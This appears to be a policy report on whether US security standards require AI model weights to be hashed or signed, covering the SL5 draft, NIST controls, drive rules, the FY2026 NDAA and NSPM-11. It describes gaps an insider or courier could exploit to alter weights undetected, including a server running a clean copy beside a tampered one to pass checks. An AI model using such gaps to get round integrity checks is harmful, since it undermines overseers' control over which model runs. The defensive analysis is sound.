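A facility could detect altered weights more reliably by removing the numerical noise. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Thinking Machines Lab on serving software that gives identical results however many requests the server is handling, provided the hardware and software stay the same. The verifier could then require an exact match. If the server also sent a hash of its intermediate values, the verifier could detect an edit to the weights in any sampled answer whose calculations the edit changed, even if the words were the same. The server could still pass this check by running a clean copy alongside the altered one, so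 the check works best with attestation of the serving software.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a server could prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing them, so users would not need to trust the server. Changing even one weight would make the proof fail. These proofs are far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

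## Do current security standards require weights to be signed?

No major American security standard explicitly requires anyone to hash or sign model weights. Some binding rules cover weights if an organization chooses to apply them that way. Several voluntary guides recommend signing, and a 2025 law directs the Pentagon to write rules against tampering. Those rules may eventually require signing. A facility could start checking signed manifests now, because the software is free and the check usually takes minutes, but staff on classified networks mostly do what written rules require.

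### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

RAND sorted defences for weights into five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal groups and insiders, SL4 covers the routine operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attack as the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

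RAND's security levels address theft. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard also names integrity as an objective and lists sabotage as a threat, but it lets developers decide how far to plan for sabotage. Under the draft, only some of the government's construction rules for secure rooms apply, and which ones depends on whether the developer is guarding against sabotage as well as theft.

The draft dates from March 2026. The SL5 Task Force (2026) updated the web edition on June 4, but it is still numbered version 0.1 and still has 43 controls. Compliance is voluntary, and a company that complied would certify its own buildings.

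Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many of the controls have blanks for details such as which files to protect or how often to check them. An overlay fills in the blanks for one kind of system.

Several of the draft's controls deal with weights directly. Each weight enclave must sit inside a single facility, with no direct network connection to any other enclave. Each organization sets its own cap on outgoing data. With a cap of 100 kB per second, transferring a 2 TB model out would take about 230 days, so in practice a copy for another enclave has to travel on encrypted drives.

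The draft also requires two authorized people to approve any operation on the weights. At least one must be a custodian with the top clearance in a five-tier vetting scheme for private companies. Two authorized people must also be in the secure area at all times, and anyone without the top clearance needs an escort.

Inside an enclave, only tested and signed code may run, and engineers may not use interactive coding tools. The accelerators must check signatures themselves, including those on the small programs that carry out individual calculations.

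### What the draft requires for the weights themselves

None of the draft's 43 controls requires a hash or signature over the weights. Of the five controls in the system-integrity section, two extend malware protection to poisoned training data and malicious prompts. The other three cover the accelerators' start-up process, their boot firmware and the code they run. Elsewhere, the draft mentions hashes or signatures only for software, firmware, start-up measurements or data in transmission.

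An accelerator could therefore meet every requirement in the draft and still run tampered weights. It would block unsigned programs, but a signed program could load an altered weight file from disk.

The draft's closest equivalent to a weight check is a control that requires cryptography to detect changes to data in transmission. The draft applies this control to the links between chips and between facilities. It also calls for data to stay encrypted from its origin until it reaches the accelerator. If the designers used authenticated encryption, which adds a check value that only someone with the key can compute, the chip would reject weights altered in transit by anyone without the key. This would be useful, but the draft does not specify authenticated encryption for weights, and an insider with the key could encrypt altered weights with a valid check value.

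For weights on a drive, the draft requires encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" during large transfers, but it does not require a check for changes, and ordinary disk encryption does not provide one. A model could therefore have less integrity protection while a courier carries it than while it moves between chips.

The draft's limited scope partly explains why it doesn't require signed weights. It is meant to cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. A later version will build on IL6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. A developer could introduce weight signing within months, so the requirement may have been left for that version. But the draft includes some rules that a company could adopt quickly, such as the ban on interactive coding tools, so it could have included a signing requirement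 too.

### What a weight control would have to add

NIST's catalogue already has a suitable control to build on, *SI-7 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*. It requires an organization to use tools that detect unauthorized changes to the software, firmware and information it lists, and to take specified actions when it finds any. An SL5 version could list the weights, adapters, tokenizer, chat template and configuration.

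Filling in that blank would not be enough, because an unsigned hash satisfies SI-7. The new control would have to require a signed manifest and list the keys that servers may accept, and should prevent the people who run the servers from changing that list.

The control would also have to specify when to check the weights. The draft mainly covers developers whose models may stay in an enclave for months, so servers should repeat the check before each load. The draft already requires accelerators to sign measurements of their start-up software, and could add a hash of the loaded weights once accelerators can attest to one.

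Converted copies need their own rule, or the first quantized model would fail the check and engineers would ask for an exemption. The control could accept copies that have passed re-derivation. It should also require servers to refuse to load files that don't match and to alert someone outside the team that runs the servers.

### Federal rules that already apply

Federal agencies must choose controls from SP 800-53 for their own systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) chooses the controls for classified and other national security systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential policy re-established the committee and named the NSA director as national manager for these systems. If the government wanted to require signed weights on every classified network, CNSS would be the obvious body to do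 it.

Several existing controls could cover weights, depending on how an organization reads them.

| NIST control | What it protects | Does it cover weights? | Is an unsigned hash enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Software, firmware and information that the organization lists | Yes, if the organization lists them | Yes |
| SI-7(15), code authentication | Software and firmware that the organization lists | Only if weights count as software | Probably not |
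| CM-14, signed components | Software and firmware that the organization lists | Only if weights count as software | No, but Pentagon cloud guidance permits it |
| MP-5, media transport | Types of media that the organization lists | Covers the drive, whatever is on it | It requires no hash |

Of these, only SI-7 is worded so that it clearly covers the contents of a weight file, since weights are information on any reading, but the organization still has to list them. A facility that listed them in its own security plan would make the check a formal requirement for its staff, without waiting for NIST or CNSS.

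CM-14 is stricter because it blocks the installation of any listed component that lacks a valid signature from a recognized certificate. myctrl.tools' *CM-14 Signed Components* lists it as a requirement for IL5 and IL6 cloud systems and for the stricter version of IL4. But the control refers to "software and firmware components", and its examples include updates, patches and device drivers.

Whether weights count as software is debatable. Swapping them can change a system's behaviour as much as a new version of the code would, but they are also numbers that a separate program reads, much like the contents of a database. The 2025 defence law lists weights as "numerical parameters", separately from source code. On a narrow reading of CM-14, a facility would have to check the signature on the Python files delivered with a model but not on the weights.

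In some cases, packaging might determine whether CM-14 applies to the weights. If the vendor delivers them inside a container image, CM-14 arguably covers everything in the image because it is software that staff install, but it may not cover the same weights delivered as loose files. A rule that depends on packaging is a poor basis for security, but it gives a facility a reason to ask for signed images.

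The Pentagon's cloud guidance allows plain hashes or self-signed certificates when ordinary signatures aren't available. A hash that came on the same drive as the weights would satisfy the guidance, even though a courier could have altered both.

NIST's latest revision of the catalogue does not close this gap. NIST (2025) issued that revision, release 5.2.0, in August 2025 to improve the security of software updates and patches. FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, still used it in *System and Information Integrity* in May 2026.

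### Rules about drives

The rules on removable media are older and more detailed, but they were written in response to different problems. In 2008 a worm spread from a USB drive into classified American military networks, and the Pentagon banned such drives for more than a year. In 2010 an Army analyst copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents onto discs. The Pentagon then ordered units to disable writing to removable media on classified computers and introduced a two-person rule for moving data to unclassified ones.

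When a unit needs to move files, trained staff, often called data transfer agents, scan them for malware and record the transfer. NIST control MP-5 similarly requires an organization to protect and track media in transport, document the journey and restrict the work to authorized people. Another NIST control, MP-7, bans portable drives with no identifiable owner.

All of these rules apply to a drive full of weights because they apply to any drive. They protect against malware coming in and secrets going out. A courier could follow every one, with a locked case, a complete log and a clean malware scan, and still deliver weights that someone had altered in staging. Two-person rules make such tampering harder but don't detect it. Australia's requirement to validate any signature or checksum on files crossing a gateway comes closer, because its wording covers weights, but it has no effect on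 a model that the developer never signed.

### What voluntary guidance recommends

Voluntary guidance is much more specific. In a list of protections for weights, RAND recommends verifying their integrity "using hashing, checksums, and digital signatures". The NSA and its foreign partners gave similar advice on AI models in 2024.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), hosted by the standards consortium OASIS Open, has the most detailed guidance on how to sign models. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the guidance in November 2025, together with a framework for responding to AI incidents. The guidance would bind a vendor only if a customer wrote it into a contract or a regulator adopted it.

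NIST is behind schedule in adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays for this purpose and aimed to publish the first draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline instead, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), and asked for comments by February 13. The outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that classify or forecast, but not the language models that facilities are now importing.

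NIST renamed the project on October 20, 2026, because a September executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". After that update, the January outline was still the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

The project is still worth watching because the page lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. NIST intends one of the five planned overlays, for AI developers, to connect SP 800-53 to SP 800-218A, an earlier guide that already recommends that developers supply hashes or signatures for their models. NIST lets organizations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so the overlays would be optional. An agency or CNSS could later make an overlay mandatory, as CNSS does with its selection of ordinary controls.

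### What Congress ordered

The defence law that Congress enacted in December 2025 is binding, but mostly on the Pentagon, which has to write the detailed rules. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces one of the two relevant sections in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). That section gave the Pentagon 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address "model tampering" and attacks through model files that run hidden code when loaded. It must also set testing and monitoring standards that protect AI systems from unauthorized manipulation.

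A signed manifest would be a natural way to meet these requirements, but the law does not require one. The law directs the Pentagon to adopt frameworks that industry recognizes, which could give CoSAI's guidance official force.

Section 1513 concerns the Pentagon's contractors and explicitly mentions weights. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must create a security framework whose strictness depends on how much harm theft of a system, or tampering with it, would cause. The most capable systems should get protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing rules to make companies that develop, store or host its AI comply.

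The framework and the contractor rules could take a long time. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the section sets no deadline for either, only for a progress update to Congress by June 16, 2026. The law also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Signing should do well on that test because checking a hash takes little compute, but re-deriving every converted copy might do worse.

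The framework is also supposed to extend existing programs, including CMMC, which certifies the cybersecurity of defence contractors. CMMC began with a law for fiscal year 2020 and took years to complete. The Pentagon has since halted its next phase, probably in part because businesses were struggling to meet the existing standards, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that in September 2026 officials were still going through contractors' suggestions for changing the program.

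### What the White House memorandum requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) sets policy for AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It requires agencies to protect the integrity of their AI systems but leaves the method to later guidance. It does not mention weights, hashes or signatures.

Its most relevant passage, on vendors, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a vendor from changing a model, and a signed manifest could help show whether the vendor had complied. The passage also has an important gap, because it does not cover a government administrator who alters the weights unless that person is working for an adversary.

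The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until October 3, to draft baseline security practices and standard testing methods. Either document could require signed weights. But the practices and testing methods go to senior officials for review before publication, which has no set date. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

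### What is known about practice on classified networks

Little public evidence shows what facilities do in practice. Neither the accounts of the Los Alamos delivery nor the court's account of how the Department tests Claude mentions anyone comparing hashes.

Some organizations probably do sign weights, because cloud systems at the secret level already have to verify signatures on software, so their staff have the certificates and procedures they would need. Section 1512 of the law also required the Pentagon to review its current AI security practices and report to two congressional committees by August 31, 2026. That report should show where the gaps are, but the law does not require the Pentagon to publish it.

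Whether standards require signed weights will matter more as agencies share models. NSPM-11 requires agencies to start exchanges of data and models across separate networks by October 2026. An agency that takes a model from an exchange may receive a copy that another agency has quantized or fine-tuned. The receiving agency would then need the other agency's conversion manifest as well as the developer's signature.
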